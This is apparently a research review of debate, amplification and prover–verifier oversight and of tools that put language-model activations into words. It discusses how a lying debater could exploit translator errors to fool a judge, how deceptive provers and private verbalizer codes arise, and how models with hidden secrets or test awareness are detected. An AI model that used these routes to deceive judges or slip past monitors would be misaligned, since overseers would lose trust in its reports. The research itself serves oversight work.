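The prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe works perfectly with exact numbers. Alice gives a count of primes for each half of every range. If her total is too high, the count for at least one half is also too high, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. Alice can divide the excess however she likes, but the counts are whole numbers, so at least one extra prime always remains for Bob to follow. If Alice tells the truth, Bob cannot win.

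Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that a translator rounds every number to the nearest ten, with fives going up. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, and Alice claims 188. She splits her excess of 20 evenly between the two halves of the range, and then evenly between the quarters. Of her five extra primes in 1–250, she puts four in the first half and one in the second, so that both counts round to the same numbers as the true ones. Bob follows the excess into this part of the range:

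| Range | True count | Alice's count | True count after rounding | Alice's count after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 168 | 188 | 170 | 190 |
| 1–500 | 95 | 105 | 100 | 110 |
| 1–250 | 53 | 58 | 50 | 60 |
| 1–125 | 30 | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| 126–250 | 23 | 24 | 20 | 20 |

At first the judge can see that Alice and Bob disagree, but not who is right. After three splits their numbers look identical, and Bob can no longer show the judge that Alice is lying. More splitting makes this worse, because every count below five reaches the judge as zero. Bob wouldn't do better in another part of the range. In 501–1,000, Alice's counts for the two halves already round to the same numbers as the true ones.

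Alice's 30 and 20 fall ten short of her 60, but a judge who punished every gap of ten would also punish honest debaters. The true count for 1–500 arrives as 100, while the counts for its halves arrive as 50 and 40. Between 501 and 1,000, Alice's false numbers add up better than the true ones. Her total arrives as 80 and the true total as 70, and in both cases the halves arrive as 40 and 40.

The rounding never changes a count by more than five, about 3% of the total, so this translator would score highly on most measures of translation quality. The rounding still ruins the debate, because debate works by narrowing the disagreement, and here it becomes too small for the translator to convey.

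A consistent bias would be even harder to notice. Suppose the system's concept of a prime includes the number 1, and the translator translates it as "prime". Alice honestly reports 169, all her counts add up, and Bob has nothing to dispute because he uses the same concept. The judge would find the mistake only by testing the number 1, and neither debater has a reason to suggest that test.

Judges have biases even when the translation is perfect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) finds that these biases can shift verdicts towards whichever side exploits them. It suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. That might help with a biased judge but is unlikely to help with a biased translator, since the judge would assess all three in translation.

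### One path or the whole tree

Amplification and debate differ most in how many messages have to be translated correctly. Suppose amplification splits a question into two subquestions, splits each of those into two more, and so on for seven levels, giving 127 questions. Suppose also that the translator gets each answer wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. (The 1% is chosen for easy arithmetic and doesn't describe any real translator.) The chance that all 127 translations are right is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%, so the chance of at least one error is about 72%.

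In amplification, the answer depends on the whole tree. Some errors won't matter, since a wrong maintenance cost may not change which of two transit systems is better. Christiano and colleagues' method also never works through the whole tree at once, because the model learns the answers to easier questions in earlier rounds. Learning this way helps with random errors. Irving and colleagues note that a model trained on examples can't do better than its examples, except by removing random errors.

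It does not help with a consistent bias, which the model learns along with everything else. If every cost arrives 5% too low, the human adds up subanswers that are already too low and passes on a total that loses another 5%. After seven levels, the final figure is about 30% too low. A translator that makes only a small error in each message can therefore produce a large error in the answer, and no single step would look suspicious.

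A debate follows only one path through the tree, so its seven messages have about a 7% chance of containing an error, compared with 72% for all 127 points. The 7% figure holds only if the path is independent of where the errors are. In the prime-counting game, Bob chooses every branch. If he is the liar and knows where the translator fails, he can steer an honest Alice to any of the 127 points, so he has a 72% chance of finding an error to exploit.

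A lying Alice can choose her argument instead. Suppose she could defend a false claim in 300 different ways, each with one false step, and the translator has a 1% chance of making any given false step look true. The chance that at least one of the 300 arguments would convince the judge is then 95%. Debaters that play thousands of games through the same translator would have the opportunity and the incentive to find such an argument.

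A judge who reads very little also has less chance to notice that something has gone wrong. In the efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge reads about 43 bits to check a trillion operations, and about 40 of those bits say which operation Bob disputes. If the translator flips each bit 1% of the time, the judge has a 33% chance of looking up the wrong operation. Alice probably carried out that operation correctly, so the judge rules in her favour even though Bob found a real error.

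### What the verifier rewards

In prover–verifier training, the verifier scores the translated solution, so the prover's reward depends partly on how the solution is translated. In Kirchner and colleagues' paint example, the deceptive solution gave 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons instead of three. A translator that rounded to whole numbers would write "about 3" for either figure. With the false step hidden, the solution would say that the job takes about three gallons, so the painter should buy four, which sounds like sensible caution.

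An imperfect translation can matter even if the prover isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the prover has two ways of solving a type of problem. The careful method is right 90% of the time, but the translator renders it clumsily, and the verifier gives its right answers an average score of 0.6. The quick method is right only 70% of the time, but its translation is clear, and its right answers score 0.8 on average. If the prover's reward is the verifier's score for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the careful method and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the quick one. Training would favour the quick method, although it is wrong three times as often.

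An answer key makes it less likely that a prover will keep benefiting from mistranslations. As the verifier trains on more labelled solutions, it should learn that those that read smoothly are wrong more often, and score them lower. The sneaky prover also helps correct the verifier, because any mistranslation it exploits becomes a training example for the next one. On problems without known answers, developers lose this correction, and the prover can continue to benefit from whatever the translator makes persuasive.

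Omission mostly reduces accuracy here. If the translator drops a necessary step, a strict verifier rejects a correct solution, which is wasteful but safe. But if most correct solutions are missing steps after translation, the verifier will learn to tolerate gaps, and it can then accept a wrong solution whose error falls in a gap.

### Translating by matching beliefs

A translator needs a standard for what a message means. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed one for AI agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection. Nobody had examples of the same message in both vectors and English, so the researchers couldn't train a translator in the usual way.

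"Translating Neuralese" defines the meaning of a message as the belief it produces in a listener about the speaker's situation. If cars usually send a certain vector when they are about to enter an intersection, a listener who receives it should believe the other car is about to enter. The best English translation is the phrase that would produce the most similar belief.

Write x for the speaker's situation, y for what the listener can see, and z for the message. The listener's belief is the probability distribution p(x | z, y), which the researchers calculate from how often speakers send z in each situation. The error in translating z as z′ is

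q(z, z′) = E[KL(p(x | z, y) ‖ p(x | z′, y))]

where E is an average over the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The translator picks the z′ with the smallest error.

Andreas and colleagues prove a guarantee about behaviour. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the translation error is at most D, a listener who relies on the translation earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than one who understands the original. For example, if the original message would make a listener 90% sure that the road is clear and the translation makes them 80% sure, the error is about 0.037 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.27. That is a fairly weak guarantee for a small change in belief, and once D reaches 0.5 it allows a loss of 1, the largest possible.

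The proof covers a simplified game with one message and one action. It assumes that the speaker and listener share a reward, and that the listener takes the best action given what the message implies.

The paper also explains why the translator shouldn't simply aim for the right action. Suppose there are three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, which counts as having many sides, and a small one with many sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", but its language has words only for "few" and "many" sides. The accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", which leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. If the translator says "few" instead, the listener always pulls the right lever, but the translation is false. A translator rewarded according to the verifier's verdict has the same incentive to choose whichever words get the right reaction.

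Andreas and colleagues tested belief matching on games about colours, birds and driving. In the test of understanding, a listener received a message and had to guess which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. They compared it with a "direct" method, which picks the phrase people most often use in the situations where the agent sends the vector. The percentages of correct guesses were:

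| | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Person to simulated person, no translation | 83 | 77 | 77 |
| Agent to simulated person, direct method | 72 | 57 | 45 |
| Agent to simulated person, belief matching | 86 | 75 | 57 |
| Person to agent, belief matching | 73 | 60 | 61 |

Belief matching is clearly better than the direct method. With colours, the simulated person did slightly better with translated vectors than with messages from people, perhaps because the agents had found a better way to describe colours. But in the driving game, the closest of the three to a real task, the translation was only a little better than guessing. The simulated person agreed with real people 77% to 83% of the time, so results for real listeners could differ.

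Oversight would be harder than these games because debaters may change how they use their vectors as they train, so the translator would have to keep relearning what the vectors mean. To do that, it needs to know the situations in which debaters send them. A driving game can supply those situations, but nobody can supply them for facts that people can't check. In those cases the translator might learn to report what a person would believe, like the dishonest reporter in the vault. The guarantee also holds only on average, and a debater can look for the worst case. Lies themselves aren't a problem for the translator, which should translate them faithfully and leave the opponent to expose them.

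### Follow-up questions

If a translation leaves something out or blurs it, the judge or a debater can often recover it by asking another question. In the prime-counting game, Bob could ask Alice to send ten times each count. For 1–125 she would have to send 340 while he sends 300, and rounding would leave both numbers unchanged. They could then narrow their disagreement to a single number as before. A judge who hears that a pump "may fail if it gets hot" can ask whether it would fail at 70 degrees, and then at 90.

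Someone first has to realise that the translation left something out. In debate, Bob can identify what Alice's message omitted and benefits from pointing it out. In amplification, the human has to suspect an omission without help. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier can't query the prover, although Hammond and Adam-Day tested versions of the prover-verifier game in which it can.

Follow-up questions are less useful against a consistent bias. Asking whether 1 is prime would expose the mistaken concept, but the judge would need a reason to ask. Follow-up questions can help against an exploitable error if the honest debater restates the point in other words, but the liar can also use the extra turn to look for another phrasing that the translator gets wrong.

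### Several translators

Adding translators works well against random errors. Suppose three translators each make independent errors 1% of the time, and the judge accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. The majority is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of an error anywhere in the tree of 127 questions falls from 72% to about 4%. The liar with 300 possible arguments would succeed about 9% of the time instead of 95%. Redundancy adds the least work when the judge reads very little. Sending each of Bob's 40 bits three times would cut the chance of looking up the wrong operation from 33% to about 1%.

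These figures depend heavily on the translators making errors independently, and translators that learned from similar data will probably share some mistakes. If half of each translator's errors are common to all three, the chance of an error somewhere in the tree is still about 48%. Voting can't correct a bias that every translator has. It is also awkward with ordinary prose, because someone has to decide whether two translations with different wording mean the same thing.

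An argument can also have built-in redundancy. The stability condition in the prover–estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits how much errors in subclaims, including translation errors, can change a conclusion. In their drug example, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim changes the conclusion at most 4% of the time. For software, the protocol pushes the prover to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if no single test is convincing.

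### New words for machine concepts

Sometimes a translation is imprecise because the human language has no word for the system's concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should create new words for such concepts. Existing words can also mislead by suggesting that the system's concept matches the human one. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that the two concepts may differ.

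Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long enough description in existing words may be able to express what a new word would, but they argue that it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. Their point applies particularly well to debate, because a debater can't repeat a paragraph-long definition in every statement.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. In the experiment most relevant to oversight, Google's Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to stand for the answers it rated highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for extremely "not good" answers, the average was 3.2 and some of the answers were refusals, which hints at the kind of answer the model rates poorly. The difference in ratings is small,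 even though the concept is simple.

People still have to learn what a new word means. Hewitt and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts taken from AlphaZero, a system with no language. This is encouraging, but those players were already about as close to AlphaZero's level as people get. A judge far below a system's level may never learn the concept, even with a word for it.

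The model itself can sometimes explain a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked Gemma to describe them. They then replaced each word with its description to see whether the model behaved the same way. On average, the words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the training examples, and the descriptions moved it 83%.

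A description can pass this test and still mislead a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that meant "in a single sentence", its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as a request to be brief, which few people would guess. So two translators can agree with each other, and even predict a system's behaviour correctly, while misleading the judge.

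New words therefore help most with blurring, and they can make a consistent bias easier to suspect. They help very little with exploitable errors, because a debater can use a new word in situations that its training never covered.

### Abstaining

When none of these remedies works, the judge can decline to decide. Abstaining can prevent a wrong verdict, though it doesn't recover what the translation lost. In the prime-counting game, a judge who knew about the rounding could refuse to rule when the two counts looked the same.

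This gives a liar a reason to aim for a draw, since Alice would lose if the numbers were exact. Irving and colleagues propose that an agent who pleads ignorance should have to defend the plea. In their example, Alice says that a game will take more than 100 moves to settle. The two then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him, and her plea fails if he wins in time. A debater who says that a point can't be translated intact could face a similar test, in which the opponent tries to restate it so that it can.

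The test applies only when an agent pleads ignorance. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if agents pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice when an agent failed to admit ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out. Abstaining also doesn't help against a consistent bias, because a judge who sees no sign of a problem has no reason to abstain.

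In amplification, how much abstaining matters depends on how well the human can work with missing subanswers. Suppose the translator recognises all its errors and leaves blanks instead. In a tree of 127 questions with a 1% error rate, there would be a 72% chance of at least one blank. If the human needed every subanswer, the original question would go unanswered in all of those cases.

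## How accurately can current tools put internal states into words?

Real translators appear to make far more mistakes than the 1% assumed in those calculations. The best-known ones turn a language model's activations into English. In one outside test, at least three quarters of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the text the model was reading. But another model that saw only these descriptions could pick out the text's continuation at least 96% of the time. A translation can evidently carry a lot of information and still be unreliable if a judge takes it literally.

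### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model that gives written answers to questions about the activations of another model, the target. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build one from a copy of the target. They put placeholder symbols before each question and add the target's activations to the oracle's own at those positions.

It learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

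- The target has an opening instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the target is behaving.
- The target reads a text, and the oracle answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a review is positive.
- The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the ones whose activations it receives. Any text can supply these examples, so nobody has to label them.

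The researchers score an oracle by how often it is right on questions they already know the answer to. In one test, they used 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They gave the oracle activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked it for the secret word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%.

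The oracle had never seen activations from models with secrets, so these results are good for an investigator who can follow up several guesses, but they are much less useful to a judge who needs one reliable answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle doesn't learn to express uncertainty and often answers when its confidence is low.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

A Natural Language Autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses three copies of a language model:

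- The target supplies the activations and doesn't change.
- The verbalizer receives one activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

To start training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads part of a text and summarizes what a language model would probably be attending to at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer without summaries, rewarding it when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation. The reconstructor keeps learning alongside it.

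The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well on this measure without being true, or even readable. When the researchers skipped the summaries in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues had seen a similar result when they rewarded a model only for correct answers. The summaries give the verbalizer a readable style to start from, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far, but its writing still got steadily worse during training.

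There is reasonable evidence that the descriptions reflect something the model uses. In one experiment, Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

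In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in 16% of runs of a coding safety test, although Claude never wrote that it was suspicious, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against Claude's actual beliefs, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect those beliefs. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, and pushing Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction.

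The rate at which the NLA detects suspicion is a sensible way to compare tests, but it doesn't measure how strongly Claude believes anything. In a blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

### Accurate themes and invented details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for openly available models. One model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text that the target had read. Another saw only the description and had to choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The percentages were:

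| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Continuation chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 99.0 |

An unsupported claim might still be accurate if it describes what the model predicts will come next, which the text so far can't confirm. But many are plainly wrong. In one example, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell as his full name, and Scott Gellell as his last name.

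Anthropic's researchers also found many false claims in the descriptions NLAs produce, and found that NLAs are better at themes than at details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage doesn't mention. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that appear at several nearby tokens. This advice is sensible for an investigator but poorly suited to debate, because a debate narrows a disagreement to a single detail, and details are what NLAs get wrong most often.

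In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined why the reconstruction score doesn't prevent this. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in the released Qwen NLA's descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is probably too low, because a related check detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time. Still, rewording the descriptions hardly affected the score, while hiding their main content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject. A separate probe recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. The verbalizer probably filled in many details that were never in the activation.

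Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. The word "lack", which made two of Google's models answer briefly, was similarly misleading.

The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so they could develop a private code, as Merlin and Arthur did with sea and sky. The evidence conflicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which they take as a sign that little was hidden in the wording. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and product listings with exactly known contents, and found private codes in all five standard runs. The reconstructor relied on particular false statements. A second reconstructor,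 trained separately, mostly ignored those statements but still used the true ones.

Part of the difference may come from the systems, since Dingeto's were tiny and the texts followed fixed templates. The tests also detect different things. Translating a false statement into French doesn't change what it claims, so a code that uses false facts could survive translation. Replacing the reconstructor is therefore the better test for this kind of code, and would be worth running on the larger NLAs.

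The two teams that measured false claims during training also disagree. Anthropic's researchers found that the rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. The teams used different models and defined a claim differently. Lek and colleagues also report their strongest correlations for an index that combines unsupported claims with bad writing, and both teams agree that the writing gets worse. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind will make the descriptions truthful.

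Lek and colleagues suggest changing the reward, because the current one can give no credit for a true and useful description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be an arrow of length 1 pointing up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to make one guess, also of length 1, and its smallest possible average squared error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the arrows that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, as do all four arrows, so the error is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

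An alternative method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For example, if the activation were an arrow and the noisy copy pointed between right and up, the word "horizontal" would indicate that the original pointed right. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards descriptions for being informative without checking whether they are true.

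### Reading the activations or guessing

The most serious criticism of these tools is that a verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may give the right answer from its general knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this criticism on two older methods, including the one that Activation Oracles extend.

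The first benchmark tested simple facts, such as the currency of a given country. With Llama 3 as both target and verbalizer, the trained verbalizer averaged 64%. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text and no activations. With Ministral, the text alone yielded 68%, compared with 61% for the verbalizer. A verbalizer could therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the target's input and answering from its own knowledge. In that case, a judge could learn just as much by reading the input.

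Li and colleagues then taught the target facts about invented people, facts the verbalizer had not been trained on. When a person's attributes matched what their name suggested, the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the countries were invented too, its accuracy was zero, although the target had learned them. The researchers also taught invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that faithfully translated the target's internal states should then score about zero. The trained verbalizer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, because it reported facts that the target had never learned.

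Later tools do somewhat better on tests of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled test, and their broader training raised accuracy on open models from about 5% to 14%. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, though the extra kinds of training made no clear difference for that model. The models with secret words provide another test, because a tool can't find the word just by recovering the input text, which doesn't contain it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve such models without retraining, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

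Subtracting one model's activations from another's is another useful control. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that each had a secret word. This should remove much of what the models have in common, including how they process the text. The autoencoder's descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models.

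Anthropic's most practical test is harder to interpret. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, and an AI auditor tried to discover it without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so the verbalizer's weights already contained information about the motivation. This hardly matters to an auditor investigating the model as a whole, but it matters more to a judge evaluating one particular answer, because the description may include information that the model contains but didn't use for that answer.

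Some controls test whether a description depends on the particular activation it is supposed to describe:

- **Swapping descriptions.** "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same subject but different answers to who lent the book. Lek and colleagues compared how probable the correct answer looked to a reader with the right description and with one from a similar text. Early in training, the right description made it roughly two to three times as probable. Later it was between three and eleven times. NLAs therefore do convey more than the general subject.
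- **Leaving out the question.** If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can guess yes. An NLA that mentions Russian without any prompting is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question changed the scores of oracles they had trained themselves by about 10%.
- **Blanking the activations.** If a reader does as well with zeros as with real activations, its answers come from somewhere else.

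*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting activations into words in two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate, fixed model answers questions about the reconstruction. A person can inspect the reconstruction, so mistakes should be easier to spot. However, this method recovers what the target model read, which a judge usually has already. It is less clear that it would reveal a conclusion the target had reached but not written.

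Dingeto proposes training the target to keep chosen information easy to read. In a small language model, a simple probe could then distinguish the verbalizer's true claims about that information from false ones. When descriptions were edited to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still ranked a true claim above a false one 95% of the time, compared with 51% without this training. The result is promising, but the chosen information was only whether certain words were present, and developers would have to know in advance what they wanted to monitor.

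### Reasoning that is never written down

All these tools read models that reason in words, at least in part. Other studies from 2026 try to read latent reasoning.

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes along its current words and a vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if nobody can read those vectors, but only 1.1 times if people can.

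The researchers tested which figure is fairer by rebuilding each vector from only the eight words the model ranked most likely at that position, or only the words it gave a probability above 3%. Performance on standard tests didn't fall. Most of the words above 3% were guesses at the final word or its neighbours. Many of the less likely words in the sets of eight made no sense, often because the model had already settled on its first choice. Monitors were about as good at reading DiffusionGemma's reasoning as Gemma's.

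This is the most reassuring result on latent reasoning, but much of it comes from DiffusionGemma's design. The model makes each vector by averaging the vectors for ordinary words, weighted by their probabilities, so the vector is already close to language. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training on outcomes alone, could make the vectors much harder to read. They also distinguish reading the intermediate states from understanding how one leads to the next, which is harder here because every word in the block can change at each revision.

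Coconut, which feeds its hidden state back in as input, has no such averaging. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first tested whether Coconut and a similar model, CODI, needed their latent reasoning. On two logic tests, the models gave almost the same answers without it. Coconut had clearly beaten a version that reasoned in words on one of these tests, but that advantage probably came from its training method rather than from hidden reasoning.

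On arithmetic problems, the models did need their reasoning in vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten words closest to each vector and searched the lists for a complete correct solution. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the lists contained 30, then 40, then 70. When a model's answer was right, they found a full solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. They found one less often when the answer was wrong. They suggest treating a missing solution as a warning that the answer may be wrong, but this also means the reasoning is harder to read in the cases a judge would most want to check.

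Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, doubt that such patterns reveal how the models reason. They trained a comparison model with fixed filler tokens in place of the vectors, so it couldn't pass a hidden state from one step to the next. Intermediate results showed up in it even more often than in CODI. They then removed the latent steps from each model and measured its accuracy on arithmetic:

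| Model | With latent steps (%) | Without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, with its training stages mixed up | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Filler tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The latent steps clearly matter to Coconut and CODI on arithmetic, and they hurt the version with mixed-up training. On logic, removing the steps made almost no difference to Coconut or CODI, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe had also found. The two studies therefore agree about when the steps matter, but not about what it takes to explain them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept any of several correct solutions, as long as each number appears before the result that depends on it. Aswal and colleagues check whether each vector matches the corresponding step of a written solution, and find that the match gets worse with every step. They also want evidence that the model uses what a reader finds.

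Dilgren and Wiegreffe partly do this. They change the numbers in a problem and check that the words closest to the vectors change to match. This shows that the vectors change with the problem, but not that the final answer depends on the part people can read. A debate about whether Alice really reached her answer the way she says should require evidence of that dependence.

A monitor may not need an explanation. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained small models to rely on a hint in the question, then tested whether monitors could tell when a hint had changed the answer. The best monitor was usually a probe on the activations at the answer, whether the model reasoned in words or in vectors.

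In mathematics, written reasoning was very helpful to a monitor trying to detect whether a model had followed a hint. When the model had followed the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. The monitor did about as well when latent steps were turned into words. Neither method helped much on common-sense questions, because a model can write a plausible case for almost any answer. One translator, trained to put latent steps into words, produced little more than "People" followed by filler.

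Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to internals matter more than whether the reasoning is latent. That is fair for questions like those in training, but the probe did worse on a new set of common-sense questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell by 0.17 and 0.25 for the two latent models, one of which ended at 0.53, and by only 0.05 for the model that reasoned in words. DiffusionGemma's result is more encouraging, but that model is far larger and its vectors are much closer to words.

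### Readers that admit uncertainty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, replace free description with a reader that receives a model's latent steps and a short list of possible answers, then estimates how likely each answer is. On CODI, the reader picked the model's eventual answer from four candidates 76% of the time for one version and 72% for another, compared with 36% and 39% when it was given blank activations. A much larger verbalizer scored about 77% on the first version but needed hundreds of times as much computation.

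The reader can also return a set of answers instead of one. The researchers first run it on n problems whose outcomes they know and record 1 − p for each, where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. They then sort these numbers from smallest to largest. For the sets to contain the true answer 90% of the time, they use the number in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as a cut-off. With 99 problems, this is the 90th number. On a new problem, the reader keeps every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off. The sets contained an average of about 1.5 of the four possible answers.

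A set of possible answers would be useful to a judge, because a set with more than one answer shows that the translation isn't precise enough to decide between them. But the guarantee holds only if new problems resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and they might not if the debaters kept learning.

In another experiment, one model sent another a private message in activations and also made a public statement. The reader compared the two and detected 93.1% of the private messages the researchers had replaced, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. A judge could use a similar reader to check whether Alice's words match what she tells her own team. However, the reader receives only a compressed version of each message, and Wang and colleagues show that a sender could hide changes in the part the compression discards.

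### Concepts without sentences

The example that relies least on language is a 2025 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, in which four grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished its chosen lines of play from weaker ones. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They then taught the grandmasters these concepts through chess positions, without verbal definitions.

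Four grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions. They then studied positions together with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better at the end than at the start, though some improved more than others. With so few players and no comparison group, practice could explain part of the improvement. The study measured whether players could find AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could explain them or settle a dispute about them.

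### Evidence from models that already know language

Apart from the chess study, all this evidence comes from models that first learned from human text, and the translators depend on that training. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so it already has the target's internal representations and can write English. A copy of AlphaZero would not know English, and AlphaZero reads no text that could be summarised to start the verbalizer's training.

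It can be difficult to use one language model to put another's activations into words. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79% for a Llama verbalizer. Zhao and colleagues report much better results across models with their two-step method, so training may be part of the problem. But the models in both studies had all learned from human writing.

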